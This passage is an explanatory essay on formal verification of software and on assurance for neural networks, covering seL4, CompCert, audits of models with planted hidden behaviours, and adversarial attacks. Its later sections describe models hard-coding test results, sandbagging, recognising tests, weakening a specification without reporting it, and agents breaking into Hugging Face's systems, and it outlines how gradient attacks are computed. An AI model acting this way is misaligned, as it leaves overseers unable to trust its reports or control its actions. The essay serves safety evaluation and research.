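- devices that can write directly to memory but never overwrite the kernel.

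In 2009 the team also had to assume that the compiler was correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the proofs now extend to the compiled machine code on two types of processor.

A later proof shows that programs cannot read one another's secrets through the kernel's memory. It took roughly 51 person-months, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). The proof does not cover *timing channels*, where one program learns something from how long another takes. The project acknowledges that its hardware model misses some channels.

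### What people have found in seL4 since

The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in testing or use since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. They also found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, such as the multicore version.

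This is the project's own account, but the contrast is persuasive. Faults turned up in the unverified parts, which much the same programmers presumably wrote, so the verified parts' clean record is probably not just due to good programmers or too few people looking.

However, "defect" here means a departure from the specification, so it doesn't cover everything a programmer would probably call a bug. In an online discussion of *The SeL4 Microkernel*, commenters describe a fault in which the kernel overwrote part of a message it had just created. The specification allowed this, so the developers had to correct the code and then amend the proof to forbid the old behaviour. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, it doesn't contradict the project's claim, because the code had met its specification.

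Klein and colleagues anticipated the complaint that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They agreed, but replied that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the code, uses simpler concepts and excludes whole classes of bugs. That is a good answer because it leaves less to check, though someone still has to read the specification. June Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns seL4's users that "verified" does not mean "no bugs", and that a system built on a verified kernel is not automatically verified.

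### Testing a verified compiler against ordinary ones

The makers of seL4 had good reason to worry about compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing 11 of them with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so the team didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Csmith had to avoid 191 situations in which the C standard lets a program do anything, because different outputs there wouldn't show that a compiler was wrong.

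This method fails if several compilers make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that they might, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers differ so much internally.

They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs, and every one silently produced wrong code for others. That includes CompCert, whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. (The proof covers only the translation, so CompCert would faithfully translate a faulty program, faults included.)

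CompCert's faults were in different places from those of its rivals. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1. The result should be true, but the compiled program returned false. Treating −1 as an unsigned 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295, would give that result. This fault and five like it were in the *front end*, the part that first reads the C code, and the proof did not cover that part at the time. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover part of the front end.

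Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field that can't hold a number below −32,768, and CompCert generated code that put −44,432 there. The model omitted this limit, so the proof did not cover it. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such a number, and it did. Ariane 5 had a similar problem with a 16-bit number, but nothing caught it.

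The team found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges code to make it faster, where the proof applied, though they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find a program that was translated wrongly, even after about six years of processor time spent searching.

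John Regehr, a member of the team, later ran two more batches of a million random programs through CompCert and found no faults. But GCC and Clang, which have no such proof, did nearly as well. GCC mistranslated one program in the first batch, and neither failed in the second. Both had their optimisers switched off, so the code they produced was slower than CompCert's. Regehr expected them to mistranslate a few programs in a million with the optimisers on.

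If any of these compilers handles a million random test programs without a failure, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that it fails on fewer than three such programs per million. CompCert's proof gives its users reason to expect a lower failure rate, even on programs unlike Csmith's, provided that its models of C and the processor are accurate. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still enter, including through those models and the way CompCert calls outside algorithms.

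### Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

*Distributed systems* run on several machines that have to agree, even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The rules for reaching agreement, called a *protocol*, are notoriously hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved them correct.

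| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved data before the new copy was safe, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect only once |

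Most of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the software ran in. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would always return a whole request.

One of the 11 occurred in code generated from the verified part itself. A function in Verdi called itself once for each item in a list, and each call used a little more memory. When one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and the server crashed. The proof was correct but did not cover memory use. My sorting example has the same weakness, because it sets aside every item in the list before inserting any of them.

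Two of the tool bugs together made IronFleet's build tool report that any program was correct, including one that asserted a falsehood. The prover that came with IronFleet could not start because the package contained the wrong version of some libraries. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which listed zero errors, but not the next one, which reported that the prover had failed.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to discard duplicate requests, a gap like the one in a sorting specification that accepts an empty list. Networks can deliver a request twice, so the server's code did discard duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because an application could discard duplicates itself. They added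 a comment to the code to make this clear. Both sides have a point, but someone who read only the word "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicates.

Deliberately changing the code is also a good way to test a specification. If someone replaces a sorting program with one that returns an empty list, and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. The tool took on average between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to rediscover the missing requirement in IronFleet.

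The team also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs and found protocol bugs in all four. This suggests that the proofs helped, though the researchers warn against comparing bug totals, because the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users.

Their figures also suggest that proving only the protocols correct would leave nearly all the reported bugs in place. Only 12 of the 555 bugs, about 2%, were in the protocols. Another 230 were in the code that stores data on a single machine, and 160 were in management tools. A protocol bug may, however, do much more harm than a bug in a management tool.

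### Checking designs at Amazon

Few companies can write 27 lines of proof for each line of code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) described an approach that takes less work. Since 2011, Amazon's engineers had written precise descriptions of difficult designs and run a *model checker* on them, a program that tries every sequence of events a description allows. Engineers don't have to write a proof, but the description must be small enough for the program to try them all.

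The race behind the AWS outage of October 2025 shows how this works. In a simplified version, copy A checks that its plan is newer than the current one and then applies it. Copy B has a much newer plan, which it checks and applies before deleting the old ones. A's two steps and B's three can occur in ten different orders:

- In six orders, nothing goes wrong.
- In two, A applies its outdated plan after B has applied the newer one, and B then deletes the plan that is in use. This is what caused the outage.
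- In the other two, B deletes A's plan first, and A then applies it anyway.

A model checker would find the four bad orders at once, however rare the necessary delay is in practice. But an engineer might describe A's check and update as a single step, because the update normally follows immediately. Only four orders would then remain, all of them safe, and the design would pass verification even though it can fail. Amazon's engineers had used such tools for about 14 years when the outage happened, but someone still has to choose which systems to describe and in how much detail.

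Programmers can also introduce bugs when they turn a sound design into code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports that this happened with Raft, a protocol with a published formal specification, partly because such specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also thinks programmers would have introduced vastly more bugs if they had started without a specification.

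Amazon has since gone beyond checking designs. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Marc Brooker and Desai, describes a mixture of formal and "semi-formal" methods. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, by Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, describes applying lighter methods to the software on the individual machines of the S3 storage service, which held more than 200 trillion objects.

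*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) describes a program that runs a billion times a second to decide whether customers' requests are allowed. At that rate, a fault that affects one request in a trillion would cause about 86 failures a day. The engineers used formal verification to make sure each change did only what they intended and did not alter the results for existing customers.

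A specification can be much easier to write when the program replaces an existing one. The new version must give the same answer as the old one to every request, apart from the intended differences. The old program's mistakes then become part of the specification, but customers may already depend on some of them.

All these accounts come from Amazon's own engineers and their collaborators. They are good evidence that a large company finds the methods worth paying for, but they can't show how many faults Amazon would have had without those methods.

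### When a language model writes the proof

Most of the effort on seL4 went into the proof. An unreliable author, such as a language model, can do this work fairly safely because a sound checker will reject any wrong proof. If a model had written the whole seL4 proof without human effort, people would have spent about 2.5 person-years on the specification, prototype and code, instead of more than 22 on the whole project.

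A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but it can't detect an inadequate specification. A model asked to produce a sorting program, a specification and a matching proof could satisfy the checker with a program that always returns an empty list and a specification that only requires the output to be in order. People could write the specification themselves, but they would probably have to revise it. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 500 changes to the two upper descriptions of the kernel. About half corrected bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. A model allowed to make such changes could get a failed proof to pass by weakening the specification without reporting it, so a reviewer would have to distinguish bug fixes from changes that make the proof easier. A model that couldn't change the specification could never finish a proof about a faulty design, and would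 need to report the fault instead of continuing to search for a proof.

Bugs in verification tools also become more serious when a model is the programmer. Fonseca and colleagues noted that a verifier's correctness matters even more if the programmer is an adversary, and this can apply even when the model isn't hostile. If a tool reports success whenever its prover crashes, and developers reward the model whenever the tool reports success, they may train the model to crash the prover.

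### Programs designed to be proved

Verified programs are unrepresentative of software in general. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 so that they could verify it. They ran the kernel on a single processor core, kept interruptions to a minimum and moved device control and decisions about memory out of the kernel. Interactions between simultaneous activities produced some of the longest-lived faults in Linux and are also among the hardest things to verify. None of the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied ran several threads at once. seL4 has a version for several cores, but its proof is unfinished and has no funding.

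We therefore can't assume that a proof of an ordinary program would take 11 person-years for every 7,500 lines. It would probably take more work, if anyone could finish it at all, and the programmers might have to redesign the program first. The redesign may be worth doing anyway, since the seL4 team thought their careful design process had saved money even before they counted the proof.

Changes to a verified program can also take a lot of work. Adding a simple request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of work on the proof. A larger set of features took several months to design and write, and then one and a half to two person-years to verify again. What the team had already proved needed only minor adjustment. But the new code relied on many new conditions, and the team had to show that the whole kernel preserved them.

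These studies begin to supply the record of failed proofs that Littlewood and Strigini needed to estimate a program's probability of perfection. But the studies cover only a few programs, and the people who built each one knew from the start what they wanted to prove.

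## Experiments on neural networks with full access

The people who verified seL4 and CompCert started from a specification of what the program should do. A researcher studying a trained network has no such specification and must work out what the parts do from the weights and experiments. Two scientists tried this kind of work on a machine that engineers already understood completely, which let the scientists check their answers.

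### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which allowed a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. The processor is deterministic, and the simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has had data this complete on a mammal's brain.

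In a *lesion study*, scientists damage or remove part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 or so each mattered to only one or two of the games. By the usual reasoning in lesion studies, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

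Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the three games from starting, but the researchers called this finding grossly misleading. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts while it starts up, disabling part of the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might need the same circuit. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needs to start, but it didn't show what the transistors do, which the researchers wanted to know.

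Another method sorted some of the chip's transistors into several "types" by their connections. One group held the transistors that store information, so the groups reflected something real. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not explain how the processor works.

One reply is that Jonas and Kording needed better questions, and they partly agree. They write that they could have learned more from the lesions if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could go further by feeding it pairs of numbers and looking for wires that always carried the sum. This reply seems right to me, but it depends on already having the idea of an adder, which was not in the data. Engineers think of adders because they build chips from a short list of standard parts, which students learn about in their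 first courses.

Nobody has a list like that for a language model. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the outputs, so different jobs need not be kept in separate places or built from parts a person would recognise. Interpretability researchers can choose inputs more freely than Jonas and Kording, who used three games, but they still have to guess what to look for.

### Computing an input that fools a classifier

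The weights are much more useful to someone who only wants to make a network fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes *adversarial examples* as inputs that expose a model's weaknesses despite being very close to inputs it classifies correctly. To see how an attacker finds them, imagine a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise.

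A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose that these run from 0 to 1, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. She lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the ones with negative weights, so every change pushes the total down. Together they lower it by

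**3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96**

A picture with a total of 0.5 therefore changes from "cat" to "dog", although a person would hardly see the difference. Raising or lowering each number at random would typically have an effect of only 0.017, about 55 times smaller (roughly the square root of 3,072), because most of the changes would cancel out. A tester could add such random noise to this picture a billion times without seeing a failure.

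Real networks have many layers, but someone who has the weights can still calculate how a slight change to each input number would affect the answer. This list of effects is the *gradient*. The attacker then

1. runs the picture through the network,
2. works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient,
3. moves every number slightly in the direction that hurts the right answer, staying within the limit, and
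4. repeats this until the answer changes.

According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), generating a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network. That is far less computation than running millions of random tests.

Networks are easier to study than most programs in one respect: an engineer can follow a gradient toward a failure even if she has no theory about what is wrong. When binary search works on a list of a billion items, nothing in its output suggests that it would crash on a slightly longer one. A programmer might notice the problem if she printed the sum of `left` and `right`, but she would need a reason to print it.

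### More than a decade of attacks and repairs

The usual repair is *adversarial training*, in which developers compute adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right answers to them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results by attacking each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models, dating from 2018 to 2024, on RobustBench's list for the 8/255 limit and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

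Surviving AutoAttack does not prove that a picture is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. *Certified accuracy* is stricter. It counts a picture only if the network classifies it correctly and a program has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these figures for six networks trained with recent methods for making such proofs possible:

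| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Right on unaltered pictures | Proved right under every permitted change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
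| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the third row, the true share of pictures that withstand every permitted change is between 35.5% and 36.8%, depending on the undecided cases. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is also poor, since classifiers trained without defences get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 right. Networks trained only to resist attacks, without aiming for a proof, usually do better under attack, but their scores are not guaranteed.

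For more than a decade, researchers have had full access to neural networks, been able to rerun them easily, and known how to compute these attacks. They have made real progress, but they still can't train a classifier of tiny photographs that is as accurate under attack as an ordinary classifier is when it isn't attacked.

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers repair a network. Correcting the fifth line of binary search fixes the overflow for every long list, whereas training a network on an altered picture of a cat changes many weights together. The network may then get that picture right but fail on a different alteration or become worse at recognising ordinary pictures.

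### Looking for a behaviour that somebody planted

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know the right answer, as with the planted faults in Basili and Selby's programs. Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites a study of models trained to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, in which prompting the models was not enough to identify them.

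Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One version flattered its users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each behaviour went into four copies:

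- Two learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it.
- In each pair, the researchers trained one copy not to confess using a milder method, and the other using a stronger one.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool.

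| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automatic auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's replies | No | 51.6% |
| A second model gets the target to write many users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |

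The best tools got the target to produce varied text, and none of them used its internals. On copies with the milder training, tools that did use the target's internals raised the success rate from 40% to 47% when the copies had learned from documents, but made almost no difference when they had learned from conversations. On copies with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

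*Sparse autoencoders*, one of these tools, break a network's activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. People can then try to label each feature. The tool sometimes helped a great deal. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this by chatting with it in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which revealed features concerning regulation and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in eight.

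In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false alarms.

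### Whether the comparison is fair to full access

The experiment probably understates how useful the weights can be. The autoencoder recorded activations on 50 general prompts, so it could only show what happens on those prompts. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers did but treated other people normally, and none of the tools that used internals helped with it. When the second model made the target write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. A fairer test might have recorded activations on prompts as varied as those messages.

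The agent also never saw the training data. Strictly, white-box access includes that data, and an investigator with 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour would surely have found it quickly. A real developer has the training data, but an unwanted behaviour may have no obvious source in it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training, because planting them changes a small and readable part of the network.

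However, the best tools needed more control than a normal chat window gives. They relied on writing the beginning of a model's reply or making it continue plain text, and companies don't always let outsiders do either.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later used the weights differently, by training an add-on that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. On AuditBench, the method succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues' own best result was 58%, so the lead may be smaller than it looks. The developers needed the weights to change the model, which then answered questions. Programmers have no equivalent, because they cannot retrain a program such as binary search to describe its own faults.

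Even the best of these methods failed in about four runs out of ten, although the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour. She runs an audit that detects 59% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

**(0.10 × 0.41) / (0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90) ≈ 4.4%**

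That reduction is useful, but few people would call it assurance. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because it is likely to miss the same behaviours again.

### Models that recognise a test

Binary search works the same way whether a tester or a customer calls it. Some programs behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel engine software did during emissions checks, but only because somebody wrote them that way. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

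Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's activations into sentences. One trained part writes a description of the activations, and another reconstructs the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. It could still mislead readers, because training might lead the two parts to use words in a way that differs from their ordinary meaning.

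Noqta (2026), a website that covered the release, gives figures from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested that the model took the task for a test without saying so on about 16% of coding tasks that involved something destructive, and on 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark. Anthropic says the share was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. If it did behave perfectly on a random 26% of the tests because it recognised them, only 74% of the clean results would count, and the 95% bound would rise modestly, from 3/*n* to about 4/*n*. But if the tests it recognised were mostly tests of dangerous behaviour, the bound would give no protection where the developer most needed it, a problem that specialists in aircraft software don't have.

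The figures are hard to check because nobody has an independent way to confirm what a model "suspects". Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose planted motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Noqta reports that in an automated auditing test, agents with the new tool identified hidden motivations 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods.

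### How far to rely on interpretability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is one of the founders of *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued that current research, with or without interpretability, would not produce highly reliable ways to judge whether superintelligent systems are safe. One of his reasons is that although researchers may find evidence of deception inside a network, it is hard to prove there is none, because they may have missed it. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

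Anthropic argues that these methods are useful in audits because they can reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. For example, a model may be aware that it is being tested, which someone who reads only its replies would not see.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Nanda also thinks that methods based only on behaviour are flawed, and wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. The two sides still disagree about how reassuring it should be when interpretability methods find no problem, and the success rates so far support his caution. But those rates come from models with planted behaviours, and methods are improving quickly enough that next year's rates may be much higher.

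Researchers have no agreed figure for the fraction of a large language model they can explain, and a high figure could be misleading. An explanation might account for 99% of a model's activity on ordinary prompts but leave out the part that determines how it responds to one rare request. Similarly, a summary of OpenBSD's network code that was 99% complete could easily have failed to mention the missing check that went unnoticed for 27 years.

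### Proving things about a network

A proof avoids this weakness because it covers every input that meets its conditions. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a requirement on the output. A tool has to prove that the requirement holds for all of those inputs or find one that breaks it.

Most tools work out how large or small each number in the network can get. Suppose a network takes one input *x* between 0 and 1, copies it into two units, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* − *b*, which is always zero. A tool that tracks only the range of each unit computes that *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. If it splits the range of *x* into ten equal pieces and treats each separately, the ranges of *a* and *b* are only 0.1 wide in each piece,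 and the tool can prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

The best tools also track how units depend on one another, so they need fewer pieces. They can't split everything, since halving the range of each number in a CIFAR-10 picture would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The winner in 2026, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
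|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is impressively large, but all 18 proofs about it concern small changes to particular pictures, and some let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which are also transformers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to handle them, yet the winning tool still failed to solve 77 of the 200 problems. Llama 3.3 has nearly a million times as many weights as these vision transformers.

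Eight of the tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had the most, 955, and its author blames its poor showing partly on a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winner had one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the people who proposed that set of problems had already removed pictures with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check, like the seL4 team's, though the organisers want this in the long run. Vibecheck, which came second, was written mostly by Claude and had no wrong answers in the main track.

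Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary between two answers can get either one, depending on how the software does the calculation. Bentley's proof of binary search had a similar weakness.

### Whether anyone can specify safe behaviour

The collision-avoidance networks suit this kind of proof because they have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and because experts can say which advice would be wrong in a given situation. The 47 refutations are also useful because each comes with an input that an engineer can examine.

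Language is much harder. The sentence filter is meant to help developers guarantee that a chatbot will admit to being a machine when someone asks, as recent EU law requires. Researchers start with a question, generate many rewordings, and use a language model to turn each into a list of numbers. Then they draw the smallest box that contains all of these lists and try to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it.

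Sceptics can object that the box is a poor substitute for the question's meaning. Some points in it match no sentence, and someone may phrase the question in words that fall outside it. The classifier also only recognises the question, so the chatbot could still answer falsely. The benchmark's supporters can reply that a verified filter is better than an unverified one, and that aircraft engineers also prove many narrow properties rather than one overall property called "safety".

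I think the supporters are right about particular duties and the sceptics are right about safety in general. A developer can define a forbidden file or a spending limit exactly, and often enforce it with ordinary code around the model. "Avoid harm" depends on facts about the world that no range of input numbers captures. This problem extends even to adversarial examples, where researchers chose limits such as 8/255 largely because they are easy to state, and a proof within such a limit does not cover a cat photographed in fog.

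### Where networks are easier, and where agents bring the difficulties back

Even apart from gradients and retraining, networks are in some ways easier to study than ordinary software. A single pass through a network performs a few kinds of arithmetic in a known order, without waiting for messages or reading a clock. Researchers can repeat it exactly if the inference software fixes the order of additions. They can also plant 14 behaviours in 56 copies of a model to measure how well an audit works. Doing the same with 56 versions of the Linux kernel would take far more work.

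Developers lose much of this simplicity when they turn a model into an agent that uses tools, talks to other agents and works for days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI's offices trying to understand what the agents had done and why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, which would also cover whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months. By comparison, Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to trace their outage to one oversized file.
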